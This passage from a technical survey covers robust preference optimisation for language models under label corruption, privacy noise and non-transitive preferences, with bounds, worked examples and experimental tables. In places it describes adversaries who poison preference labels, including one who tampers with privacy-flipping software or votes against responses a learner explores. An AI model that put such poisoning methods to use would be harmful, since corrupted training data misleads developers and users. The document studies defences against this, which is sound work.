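Reversing a pair's preference probability takes a shift of twice its reward difference. If the adversary does this to a fraction α of the pairs, each with a reward difference of 1, S equals 2αn and the floor is proportional to √(2α). For R = 1, G = 2 and α = 0.01, the floor is about 4, well above the range of the rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues obtain the usual rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when S grows no faster than log n. For 100,000 comparisons, log n is 11.5, which allows about six such reversals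 if the constant multiplying log n is 1.

This model can't represent an adversary who sets a label with certainty, because no finite shift makes the probability exactly 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover strong contamination in full. In other respects it is broader than the assumptions for R³M, since it limits only the total size of the shifts, not their number or individual sizes.

As with R³M, the theorem's condition on λ makes every estimated outlier term zero. The theorem requires λ to be at least σ(R), which puts the threshold log(1/λ − 1) at −R or lower, and no margin can be below −R when rewards lie between 0 and R.

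Chen, Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 public comparisons and measured its length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4. The full method, DPO-COV with λ = 0.7, reached 7.6%, compared with 6.3% for standard DPO. The version with only the length penalty reached 7.3%, and the version with only outlier terms reached 7.0%. The version with only the pessimistic term did worse than standard DPO, at 5.5%. These differences are small, and they provide little evidence about resistance to corruption because the errors in the public labels are unknown.

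### What changes when rewards are observed

If the data contain numerical rewards instead of comparisons, a floor linear in the amount of corruption is possible even for general function classes. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary who alters rewards and transitions while the data are being collected, and assumes that the learner knows the total size of the corruption, ζ. The floor is ζ/n divided by a coefficient for how well the data explore the function class. In a linear model with d features, it becomes d·ζ/n, which matches a known lower bound.

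For a single step, the observed reward for a prompt and response z is f(z) plus noise plus a corruption ζᵢ. Ordinary least squares has the problem described at the start of this section. If the proof bounds each prediction error by 1, the total squared error is of order ζ and its square root is of order √ζ.

Ye and colleagues avoid the square root by giving less weight to data points with high uncertainty, which are those with few similar neighbours. A point's uncertainty is the largest difference between two functions in the class at that point, relative to their total difference on the weighted dataset. In a linear model with one feature per topic, it depends on how many data points the topic has. With the method's tuning constant at 0.1, points from a topic with 100 or more examples keep full weight, while those from a topic with four examples get a weight of about 1/25. An adversary then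 gains little by attacking topics with few examples, where each altered reward would otherwise do the most harm. Because the weights depend on each other, the algorithm computes them iteratively, and accuracy within a factor of two is enough.

The weights can't correct the errors on a common topic if the adversary controls all of its rewards. With twenty equally common topics, each with its own feature, and every reward on one of them shifted by 1, the average corruption ζ/n is 0.05. The floor is linear in the corruption, but the factor of d raises it to d·ζ/n = 20·0.05 = 1, which is as large as the shift itself.

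Zhou, Wu and Orabona describe √α as the best known dependence, even when rewards are observed. Ye and colleagues obtain a better dependence, but their adversary acts during data collection rather than afterwards.

Part of the method seems to carry over to comparisons. A preference label is also a true value, the preference probability, plus noise and corruption, so one could run the same weighted regression on pairs of responses. Pessimism is harder to carry over. With observed rewards, the algorithm can lower the estimated value of each poorly covered response separately. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the algorithm has to apply pessimism to differences or to whole reward functions. Mandal and colleagues search over whole reward functions, which requires the best achievable value to be a convex function of the reward parameter. Convexity holds in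 a linear Markov decision process but generally fails when the parameters are the weights of a neural network. They expect their method for uniform coverage could use the result for general classes, but that their other two methods need new proof techniques.

SquareχPO avoids this search because its χ² penalty supplies the pessimism without a set of plausible rewards.

### The guarantees side by side

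The floors in this table show only the dependence on the amount of corruption and, under uniform coverage, on ξ. "Chosen" means the adversary decides which items to change.

| Method | Corruption allowed | Function class | Coverage | Corruption floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SquareχPO (Weng and colleagues) | Huber, labels only | General | Single policy | α |
| SquareχPO (derivation above) | Chosen labels | General | Single policy | √α |
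| RLHF (Zhou, Wu and Orabona) | Chosen labels | Linear rewards | Single policy | √α |
| RLHF (Zhou, Wu and Orabona) | Chosen labels | Linear rewards | Uniform | α/ξ |
| DPO (Zhou, Wu and Orabona) | Chosen labels | Log-linear policies | All policies | √α |
| Trimmed likelihood, one oracle call (Mandal and colleagues) | Chosen labels and trajectories | Linear | Uniform | Nearly α/ξ |
| Pessimistic search, value oracle (Mandal and colleagues) | Chosen labels and trajectories | Linear | Relative condition number | α^(1/4) |
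| Pessimistic search, gradient oracle (Mandal and colleagues) | Chosen labels and trajectories | Linear | Relative condition number and generalized coverage ratio | √α |
| R³M (Bukharin and colleagues) | k bounded shifts | Finite table | None, since the bound covers only the reward error on the data | √(k/n) |
| DPO-COV (Chen, Li and colleagues) | Shifts of total size S | Convex reward class | Optimal policy | √(S/n) |
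| Uncertainty weighting (Ye and colleagues) | Observed rewards and transitions, total change ζ | General | Single policy | ζ/n |

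## Private labels, online labels and preferences without a reward

The guarantee for SquareχPO assumes that no privacy mechanism has flipped the labels, that all labels are collected before training starts, and that a reward explains the honest labels. The square loss still has a guarantee without these assumptions, because the contamination analysis depends only on how far bad labels can move the average label on each pair.

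### Bad labels before and after the privacy noise

Labels can be corrupted before or after randomized response, which deliberately flips some of them to protect annotators at privacy level ε. An annotator who clicks at random corrupts the label before this step. A database fault corrupts it afterwards, as does an annotator who tampers with the flipping software and sends a chosen answer directly.

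SquareχPO uses the same loss in both cases, so the developer doesn't have to know the order. Let the labels z be −1 or 1, so that honest labels on a pair average 2p−1. The flips divide this average by c(ε), and the algorithm multiplies each label by c(ε) to compensate. It minimizes

Σᵢ ( 2pᵢ(π) − 1 − c(ε)·zᵢ )².

Expanding the square shows that, up to a constant, this is the de-biased loss with the square loss in place of the log loss.

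On this scale, corruption before the flips moves the average label by at most 2α. The flips divide this shift by c(ε), the rescaling multiplies it by c(ε) again, and the shift is still at most 2α. Bad labels that arrive after the flips have not gone through the division, but the rescaling multiplies them all the same. The shift can then be close to c(ε) times as large. Weng and colleagues therefore bound the suboptimality gap by the order of

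κ·( c(ε)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + α ) for corruption before the flips, and

κ·( c(ε)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + c(ε)·α ) for corruption after them.

At ε = 0.5, c(ε) is 4.08. With α = 0.02, the last term is 0.02 in the first case and about 0.08 in the second, before multiplication by κ.

No method can avoid this difference. The flips shrink the gap between two true probabilities p and p′ to (p′−p)/c(ε), so contamination after the flips can hide any gap up to c(ε)·α/(1−α). In the example this limit is 0.083, so no method can distinguish a true probability of 0.46 from one of 0.54. Contamination before the flips can hide a gap of at most 0.020.

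The table shows how privacy weakens the protection against later corruption. The last column gives the share of bad labels that can reverse the preference on a pair where 55% of honest annotators agree.

| When the bad labels enter | Last term at α = 0.02, before κ | Bad labels that reverse a 55% majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flips, any ε | 0.02 | 9.1% |
| After the flips, ε = 4 | 0.021 | 8.8% |
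| After the flips, ε = 2 | 0.026 | 7.1% |
| After the flips, ε = 1 | 0.043 | 4.4% |
| After the flips, ε = 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.4% |
| After the flips, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.5% |

A developer who promises strong privacy should therefore take particular care to secure the flipping software and everything after it. If corruption happens at both points, the total floor is the sum of the two.

The first analysis, by Zhou and colleagues, had floors of √α and √(c(ε)·α), which are 0.14 and 0.29 in the example. Zhou, Wu and Orabona find the same ordering for linear models with an adversary who chooses which labels to change. In that setting, corruption after the flips contributes c(ε)·√α, or 0.58.

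Without contamination, the choice of loss seems to matter little. Weng and colleagues trained GPT2-large on 1,442 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with labels randomly flipped for privacy at ε = 0.5. By the c² rule, these labels are equivalent to about 86 clean ones. A Llama model judged the trained models' responses against those of the fine-tuned starting model on 170 prompts, over five random seeds. Win rates were 61.5% for the likelihood correction, 62.0% for the de-biased log loss and 61.6% for the square loss, with standard deviations of two to three points.

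### Privacy for whole examples

Randomized response protects only the label and is designed for annotators who don't trust the developer. Under central differential privacy, a trusted developer sees the raw data and limits how much the finished policy can reveal about them. Changing any one example, including its prompt and responses, can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε. In this setting, contamination can happen only before the privacy step.

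Zhou and colleagues achieve this with the exponential mechanism, which picks a policy at random and favours those with a low loss. If L(π) is the total square loss on the ±1 scale, the probability of choosing π is proportional to

exp( −(ε/8)·L(π) ).

Changing one example changes L(π) by at most 4, so it multiplies exp(−(ε/8)·L(π)) by at most e^(ε/2). The sum that normalizes the probabilities also changes by at most that factor, so the probability of any policy changes by at most the permitted factor of e^ε. The mechanism relies on a bounded loss because, if the loss were unbounded, a single example could determine which policy is selected.

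The random choice costs little accuracy. A policy whose total loss is t above the minimum is e^(−εt/8) times as likely as the best one, so with probability 1−δ the chosen policy is within 8·log(|Π|/δ)/ε of the minimum. The gap is then of order

κ·( (1 + 1/√ε)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ).

At ε = 0.1, the privacy factor is 4.2, compared with 20 for randomized response.

The √α comes from the older analysis of the square loss. Combining two published results reduces it to α, though neither paper states the combined bound. The sharper lemma by Weng and colleagues allows for excess training loss, and the exponential mechanism keeps that excess small.

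For linear rewards with d features, privacy adds error of order √(d/(nε)). With earlier methods, the added error grows only like d^(1/4), but they use a weaker definition of privacy, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability.

Zhou and colleagues present their algorithm as a benchmark for future algorithms and point out that it is not computationally efficient, because it must sample from a distribution over the whole policy class. For a neural network, nobody knows how to draw weights exactly from this distribution.

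### Labels collected during training

An online learner can generate responses that π_ref rarely produces and have them labeled. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with clean labels. Its algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss and was the first practical online exploration method with a guarantee for general function classes. SquareXPO, by Weng and colleagues, replaces XPO's log loss with the square loss.

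SquareXPO starts from π_ref and runs for T rounds. In round t:

1. A user submits a prompt. The current policy writes one response, a, and π_ref writes another, ã.
2. The user says which is better. A bad source may replace this label, and randomized response may flip it.
3. The learner adds the pair to its data and chooses the next policy by minimizing, over all rounds i up to t,

γ·Σᵢ log π(ãᵢ|xᵢ) + Σᵢ ( 2pᵢ(π) − 1 − c(ε)·zᵢ )².

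The predicted probability pᵢ uses DPO's implicit reward, without χPO's extra linear term. The ICML 2026 version of the paper has a minus sign before the square loss, which would make the learner choose the worst fit. The sign has to be a plus for the proof to work. The minus is correct in the companion algorithm PrivXPO, where the corresponding sum is a log-likelihood.

The term with γ > 0 makes the learner explore by penalizing policies that give high probability to the responses of π_ref. To see why this is a form of optimism, take the identity r = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z from the derivation of DPO. There, β·log Z(x) is the best value that the KL-penalized objective can reach under r. Averaging over responses from π_ref gives

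β·log Z(x) − E_ref[r] = −β·E_ref[ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) ].

The left side is the improvement over π_ref that is possible if r is the true reward. A policy that makes the reference responses unlikely therefore has an implicit reward under which a large improvement is possible. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, SquareXPO picks the one with the most optimistic implicit reward. In the next round, that policy generates responses that its implicit reward rates highly, and the new labels either favor or disfavor them.

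In the earlier example with four responses, one of two rare responses had reward 1 and the other 0, and an offline dataset often contained neither. An optimistic learner would start generating one of the rare responses. In honest comparisons against the safe response, which has reward 1/2, the good rare response wins 62% of the time and the bad one 38%. About 60 labels can distinguish these rates at two standard errors.

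Because the learner creates its own data, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well π_ref covers the best policy. It depends on coverability, the coefficient

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max over π in Π and all (x,a) of π(a|x)/μ(a|x).

Here μ is any distribution over responses to each prompt. Concentrability measures how well the available data cover a policy, while coverability measures how well the best imaginable dataset could cover all policies at once. For a single prompt, the best μ is proportional to the highest probability that any policy gives each response, so

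C_cov = Σ_a max over π in Π of π(a|x).

With two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, however rarely π_ref produces the second. The offline coefficient was 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response π_ref produces with probability 0.001. Coverability is large when the policies in the class behave very differently. If 10,000 policies each always give a different response, it is 10,000, and for the class of all policies it equals the number of possible responses.

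For corruption before any flips, the bound on the gap is of order

κ_cov·( c(ε)·√(log(|Π|T/δ)/T) + α ), where κ_cov = (V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·log T·√C_cov.

When labels are corrupted after the flips, α is again replaced with c(ε)·α. The gap includes the KL penalty, and V_max now bounds |β·log(π/π_ref)|. This condition is much milder than the offline one because the logarithm grows slowly.

The exponential in R_max remains, because SquareXPO compares every new response with one from π_ref, which is often a weak opponent.

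Because κ_cov contains log T, the printed floor rises slowly as training continues. Choosing γ separately for the sampling and contamination terms in the same proof reduces the floor's growth to √(log T), which is still a 41% rise between a thousand and a million rounds.

Choosing γ requires an upper bound on α, as choosing β does in the offline algorithm. γ can shrink like 1/√T when the labels are clean, but it has to stay above a constant multiple of α when they are contaminated. Otherwise, contaminated labels could make a good response look poor, and the exploration term would be too weak to make the learner try it again.

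Another practical problem is that SquareXPO returns the best policy from all rounds, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. The proof bounds the average gap over the rounds, so a policy from a randomly chosen round has the same guarantee on average. The experiments by Weng and colleagues cover only offline training.

They note that the proof also covers a bad source that reacts to all earlier rounds, although their basic definition excludes such a source. Conditional on any past, a source that replaces the next label with probability α can move that label's average by at most 2α. An attacker may therefore watch which responses the learner is exploring and vote against them, but still can't choose which rounds to corrupt. For example, an attacker who controls every label in the first 200 of 10,000 rounds supplies only 2% of the labels, but no α below one half covers this case.

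### Preferences that no reward explains

Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c* in that order, a third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each two thirds of the time. Every annotator is consistent and has made no mistake, but no reward function can produce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model gives the responses equal rewards, so every policy looks equally good. Yet a policy that always gives *a* loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives *c*.

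The general preference model allows any probability P(a beats b | x). Let ℓ(x,a,b) = 2·P(a beats b | x) − 1, which is 1 if a always wins and −1 if it always loses, and let ℓ(π,π′) be its average when π and π′ write the two responses. The minimax winner is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

π_MW = the policy in Π that maximizes min over π′ in Π of ℓ(π,π′).

In the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time and draws with every opponent. The duality gap measures how far a policy π̂ is from this ideal:

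DG(π̂) = max over π of ℓ(π,π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂,π).

Since ℓ(π,π̂) = −ℓ(π̂,π), the duality gap is twice the margin by which the best opponent beats π̂. The policy that always gives a has a gap of 2/3, and the equal mixture has a gap of 0.

### Learning by self-play

Iterative SquareχPO, by Zhou and colleagues, first estimates ℓ over a class 𝓛 of preference functions by fitting ℓ(x,a⁰,a¹) to the recorded labels with least squares. If the labels are private, it multiplies them by c(ε) before fitting. Under central privacy, it uses the exponential mechanism instead of least squares. The later steps use no labels, so contamination affects only the first step.

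The second step collects m unlabeled response pairs from π_ref and runs T rounds of self-play. In each round, the current policy generates an opponent's response to every prompt, and a response's reward is its estimated ℓ against that opponent. The next policy maximizes this reward minus two penalties, the mixed χ² and KL penalty for diverging from π_ref and a similar penalty for diverging from the current policy. As in SquareχPO, the algorithm finds the next policy by regression, but here it fits differences in implicit reward to differences in estimated reward.

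Suppose the current policy in the cycle outputs a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each. The average rewards are then 0 for a, −1/12 for b and 1/12 for c, so the update moves probability from b to c. Once c is too common, b gains probability. Because self-play can keep cycling, the algorithm returns a policy from a randomly chosen round, which amounts to averaging over all rounds.

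### Why covering one policy is no longer enough

To achieve reward close to that of π*, a learner needs data about π* and some caution about other policies. A minimax winner must do well against every opponent, so the learner also needs to know how its responses compare with those that π_ref rarely generates.

For example, suppose π_ref produces a and b half the time each and c practically never, and that a and b tie. In one world, c always beats a but loses to b 75% of the time. In the other, a and b swap roles. The minimax winner is the policy that always produces b in the first world and the policy that always produces a in the second. The data cover both policies well, with a coverage coefficient of about 2, but look the same in the two worlds. An even mixture of a and b loses to c 62.5% of the time in either world. The learner's best option is to produce a, b and c a third of the time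 each, but an opponent can still beat it 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a tie between a and b would force c to have the same record against both, so neither world would be possible.

Huang and colleagues had already proved that single-policy concentrability can't suffice for general preferences. Zhou and colleagues instead use the unilateral concentrability coefficient

C_uni = max over π in Π and all x, a, b of π(a|x)·π_MW(b|x) / (π_ref(a|x)·π_ref(b|x)).

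C_uni is small only if the data contain comparisons between the minimax winner's responses and those of every possible opponent. If c has probability 0.001 in the example, C_uni is 2,000.

### The bound and its square root

For corruption before any flips, the duality gap is of order

C_uni·( V_max·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + c(ε)·√(log(|𝓛||Π|/δ)/n) + √(α·log(|Π|/δ)) ).

If labels are corrupted after the flips, c(ε)·α replaces α in the bound. A second form of the bound allows poorer coverage. It replaces C_uni with any limit C on how far opponents may be from π_ref, and adds the extra margin by which opponents beyond that limit can win.

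The bound contains no exponential in R_max because the duality gap measures win rates, which the proof never has to convert into rewards. However, the assumptions are stronger, since 𝓛 must contain the true preference function, and Π must contain the result of the regularized update for every policy in Π and every function in 𝓛.

The logarithm of the policy class size now also multiplies the contamination rate. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the last term is 0.41 before including coverage and constants, while the duality gap is at most 2. The logarithm comes from the random opponents in self-play. Their noise averages out over the rounds, but the theorem sets the number of rounds to at most 1/α, which is 100 here and too few for this to work well.

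Weng and colleagues applied their sharper least-squares lemma only to the Bradley–Terry model, but inserting it into the general bound for self-play improves the floor here too. With 1/α² rounds instead of 1/α, and β equal to α instead of √α, every contamination term becomes linear in α, and the floor is of order

C_uni·α·√(log(|Π|/δ)).

In the example, this lowers 0.41 to 0.041 and raises the number of rounds from 100 to 10,000. The assumptions on Π must then hold for the smaller β.

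## Practical robust losses and how to test them

Developers who suspect bad labels can also use losses that the theorems for SquareχPO don't cover. Those below keep DPO's implicit reward and change only how the loss treats each label. They have weaker proofs but have been tested in larger experiments, most of which flip labels at random or add no errors.

### The losses

As before, m is the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser, and s = σ(m) is the probability the policy implicitly gives to the recorded label. Standard DPO minimizes the average of −log s.

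Label smoothing, the loss of conservative DPO, mixes in a small share c of the loss on the opposite label:

−(1−c)·log s − c·log(1−s).

For a single label this is smallest at s = 1−c, so at c = 0.1 training stops increasing a margin once it reaches 2.20. Standard DPO would keep increasing it. Label smoothing thus limits how confidently the policy can fit a wrong label, but it has no guarantee under corruption. (Fujisawa and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign between its two terms, which would make it a multiple of robust DPO's loss.)

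Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, minimizes

−β′·log( average of s^(1/β′) ), where the developer chooses β′ > 0.

The Dr. DPO loss equals the minimum, over all reweightings of the data, of the weighted log loss plus β′ times the KL divergence between the reweighted and the original data. It uses the most favourable reweighting, whereas robust optimization normally uses the least favourable, so it gives little weight to labels to which the policy assigns low probability. When β′ is very large, the loss reduces to standard DPO. According to Fujisawa and colleagues, the theory behind Dr. DPO bounds the parameter error, and the bound grows with the contamination rate.

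Hölder-DPO, their own method, replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with one that is less sensitive to outliers. The loss on one label is

−(1+γ)·s^γ + γ·s^(1+γ),

where γ is 2 by default. At γ = 1 it equals (1−s)² − 1, which is the square loss over probability minus a constant. Hölder-DPO therefore contains SquareχPO's loss as a special case, though without the clipping and the χ² penalty.

At γ = 2 the loss is −3s² + 2s³, and the losses on the two possible labels of a pair always add up to −1. Such a loss is symmetric. If labels flip at random with rate η, its average becomes

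(1−η)·ℓ(s) + η·ℓ(1−s) = (1−2η)·ℓ(s) − η,

which has the same minimum as with clean labels for every η below one half. The developer doesn't need to know η. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 has this property too, since it maximizes the average of s.

The drawback of a symmetric loss is that it doesn't account for how strong a preference is. If more than half the labels on a pair favour one response, the loss is smallest when the policy prefers that response with certainty, whether the share is 55% or 99%. In the earlier example with length-biased annotators, DPO learned a 7.4-fold preference for the longer of two equally good responses. A symmetric loss pushes the policy towards always choosing the longer one.

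This behaviour arises because Fujisawa and colleagues evaluate one term of the divergence only at the recorded label, an approximation they list among the method's limitations. Summing that term over both possible labels would give 3(1−s)² − 1 at γ = 2, which is again the square loss.

Two further methods estimate how often labels flip. FA-DPO, by Xu and colleagues, minimizes the average of

−log( (1−ε_x)·s + ε_x·(1−s) ),

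where ε_x is the flip probability that their logistic model predicts for the example. With a constant ε_x, this is the likelihood correction for a known flip rate. One theorem shows that if ε_x is right, the loss has the same minimum on flipped data as the ordinary loss on clean data. Another shows that gradient descent finds the right flip model quickly if the policy's preference probabilities are already exact. Each theorem assumes what the other is supposed to deliver, so neither proves that training both together succeeds.

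Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same likelihood but give each annotator k a separate flip rate η_k. Their method alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that a label is correct,

w = (1−η_k)·s / ( (1−η_k)·s + η_k·(1−s) ).

The second trains the policy on −w·log s − (1−w)·log(1−s) and sets η_k to the average of 1−w over that annotator's labels. If η_k is 0.1 and a label contradicts a learned reward difference of 3, w is 0.31, so the loss gives weight 0.31 to the recorded preference and 0.69 to its reverse.

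Cao and colleagues prove that these updates converge to each annotator's true reliability if the honest probabilities are not all one half and the policy already matches them exactly. But the developer is still trying to learn those probabilities. The model also assumes that an annotator errs at the same rate on every pair, which is false for someone who always picks the longer response.

The theorems for Hölder-DPO, FA-DPO and RE-PO contain no coverage term and don't bound the suboptimality gap. All these methods use DPO's implicit reward, so they share its weakness on responses that are rare in the data. A developer could reduce that weakness by computing s with χPO's φ(u) instead of log u.

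### Influence functions and redescending losses

An influence function measures how far a small amount of contamination moves the fitted parameters. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize the average loss when a share ε of the labels comes from a bad source. The influence function is the size of the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0. For a loss that is an average over labels, it equals

| H⁻¹·E_bad[∇ℓ] |,

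where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at its minimum and E_bad averages over the bad labels. The gradient ∇ℓ of a label is the gradient of its margin times a weight, so the choice of loss matters mainly through this weight.

A loss is redescending if the influence of a bad label falls to zero as the policy's disagreement with the label grows without limit. The table gives the weights at several margins, with c = η = ε_x = 0.1 and β′ = 1. It omits a factor in Dr. DPO's weights that is the same for all labels.

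| Loss | m = 4 | m = 0 | m = −4 | m = −8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Robust DPO | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.125 |
| FA-DPO and RE-PO | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Square loss (Hölder-DPO, γ = 1) | 0.0006 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.002 | below 0.000001 | 0 |

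Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO is redescending if the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities stay bounded. They call it the first such variant of DPO and list Dr. DPO among the variants that lack this property. They seem to be mistaken about Dr. DPO. Its loss is −β′ times the logarithm of the average of s^(1/β′), so minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing that average, and the gradient of s^(1/β′) vanishes as s goes to zero. The square loss is redescending for the same reason, and so are FA-DPO and RE-PO when their flip rates are fixed and above zero.

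The property protects only against labels that the policy already confidently rejects. On a close pair with a margin of −0.2, a wrong label still has 98% of the maximum weight under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, and moderate contamination can reverse the majority on such pairs. The property also doesn't help once the policy has learned reversed preferences on a topic, because the wrong labels there have positive margins and any remaining honest labels look like outliers.

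### Why bounds have to grow with contamination

Fujisawa and colleagues argue that earlier guarantees are too weak because the bounds get worse as the contamination rate rises. They hold that a robust method should recover the clean preference distribution even when many labels are wrong.

Under Huber contamination alone, honest probabilities up to α/(1−α) apart can produce identical data, which no method, redescending or not, can distinguish. Any correct worst-case bound must therefore grow with α.

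Hölder-DPO can do better only under an extra assumption called tail contamination. The policy class must contain a policy that matches the honest preferences exactly and gives the bad labels almost no probability, in the sense that the average of s^γ over the bad labels is close to zero.

For random flips and γ = 2, this average is p(1−p) on a pair with honest probability p, while honest labels on the same pair average 1 − 3p(1−p). At p = 0.99 the two averages are 0.01 and 0.97, so bad labels are easy to distinguish. The averages are closer at p = 0.73, where they are 0.20 and 0.41, and nearly equal at p = 0.55, where they are 0.25 and 0.26. The assumption therefore holds only if almost every pair has an obvious winner and the bad source picks the other response.

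Heavy contamination is much less harmful in such data. If every honest probability is below 0.05 or above 0.95, the probabilities for opposite preferences on a pair differ by at least 0.9. Contamination can make them indistinguishable only when α is at least 47%. But a probability of 0.95 requires a reward difference of about 2.9, and many real comparisons have smaller differences.

The same assumption supports Hölder-DPO's estimate of the contamination rate. The method fits a scale factor ξ along with the policy and reports 1−ξ. At γ = 2, with A_k for the average of s^k over the data,

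ξ = A₁·A₂/A₃.

This estimate equals the contamination rate if the policy gives every honest label probability 1 and every bad label probability 0. But suppose all the labels are honest and the rewards in every pair differ by 1. If the policy has the correct probabilities, the estimate is 14%. If the symmetric loss has pushed those probabilities to 0 or 1, the estimate is 27%, which is the share of honest labels that favor the worse response.

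Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of Anthropic's HH dataset is contaminated, even before any labels are artificially flipped. Much of that could be ordinary disagreement. Among the examples their method removed, they found many harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, so neither was clearly better. Removing the flagged examples improved every method they tested, and DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. These gains don't show that the removed labels were wrong, since dropping close calls can also help training.

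### Experiments with random flips

Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive continuations of film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Over ten random seeds, Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate. The test suits the method because the data contain no honest disagreement. The original labels always favored the response that a sentiment classifier scored higher, and the researchers dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less.

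They also varied γ with 40% of the labels flipped. The last column follows from the two before it.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated contamination | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The first row is effectively a test of the square loss, and it has the lowest reward. One likely reason is that the square loss fits the label frequencies after flipping. Its optimum on an obvious pair is a probability of 0.6, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, while γ = 2 pushes the probability toward 1. A smaller β might close part of the reward gap. At the default γ = 2, the estimated contamination rate is far too low.

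On larger models the differences are smaller. With 40% of the labels flipped in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset of 18,000 messages, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred one at these rates:

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The published experiment on SquareχPO is also a test of random flips. It used synthetic finance data with planted errors and privacy flips at ε = 0.5. In Appendix E of their paper, Zhou and colleagues made the low-risk response the true winner in every pair, and every planted error favoured the high-risk one, so each label was wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. The paper has no run with planted errors alone and tests only one value of α.

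Weng and colleagues compared the likelihood correction, the de-biased log loss and the square loss using the same data and training setup, with the privacy flips but no planted errors. Win rates ranged from 63.8% to 65.8%, with standard deviations of one to six points. SquareχPO had scored 67.0% when errors were planted before the flips. More corruption can't explain a higher score, so differences of this size are probably noise. Their PKU-SafeRLHF labels also had only privacy flips, so neither dataset shows how the losses compare on adversarial labels.

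### Experiments with flips that depend on the example

Xu and colleagues ran a harsher test, using a logistic model to assign each pair a flip probability from features such as response length. They reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the model so that the chosen share of the dataset crossed this threshold. This reversed all the labels in whole groups of similar pairs, which Huber contamination at a rate below one half cannot do.

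The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on clean test pairs, and the second is the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, both in percent. HH Golden is a version of Anthropic's dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses.

| Data and share flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
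| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2 / 67.0 | 67.2 / 66.7 | 70.1 / 65.6 | 73.1 / 66.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| HH Golden, 0% | 98.9 / 87.0 | 99.2 / 88.4 | 96.8 / 77.3 | 99.6 / 88.7 |
| HH Golden, 20% | 83.5 / 30.0 | 82.5 / 62.3 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 98.1 / 82.9 |
| HH Golden, 40% | 58.6 / 26.9 | 60.9 / 49.1 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |

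FA-DPO hardly loses accuracy, because its flip model can identify the reversed groups and flip their labels back. But the test favored FA-DPO, because its flip model had the same logistic form as the model that generated the flips. Although the flip model used only response lengths, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. A bias that depends on the topic or on how confident a response sounds would be a fairer test.

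Skipping FA-DPO's warm-up phase, which trains the flip model before training alternates between the two models, lowered accuracy on HH Golden with 20% flips from 97–99% to 77–85%. FA-DPO was also tested on larger models, using UltraFeedback with 40% flips. On Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO. On Mistral-7B, it was 59.0%, compared with 35.4% for DPO.

### Experiments without added errors

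Cao and colleagues compared several robust losses on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts, with no errors added to the data. The table gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges responses against reference answers.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
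| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

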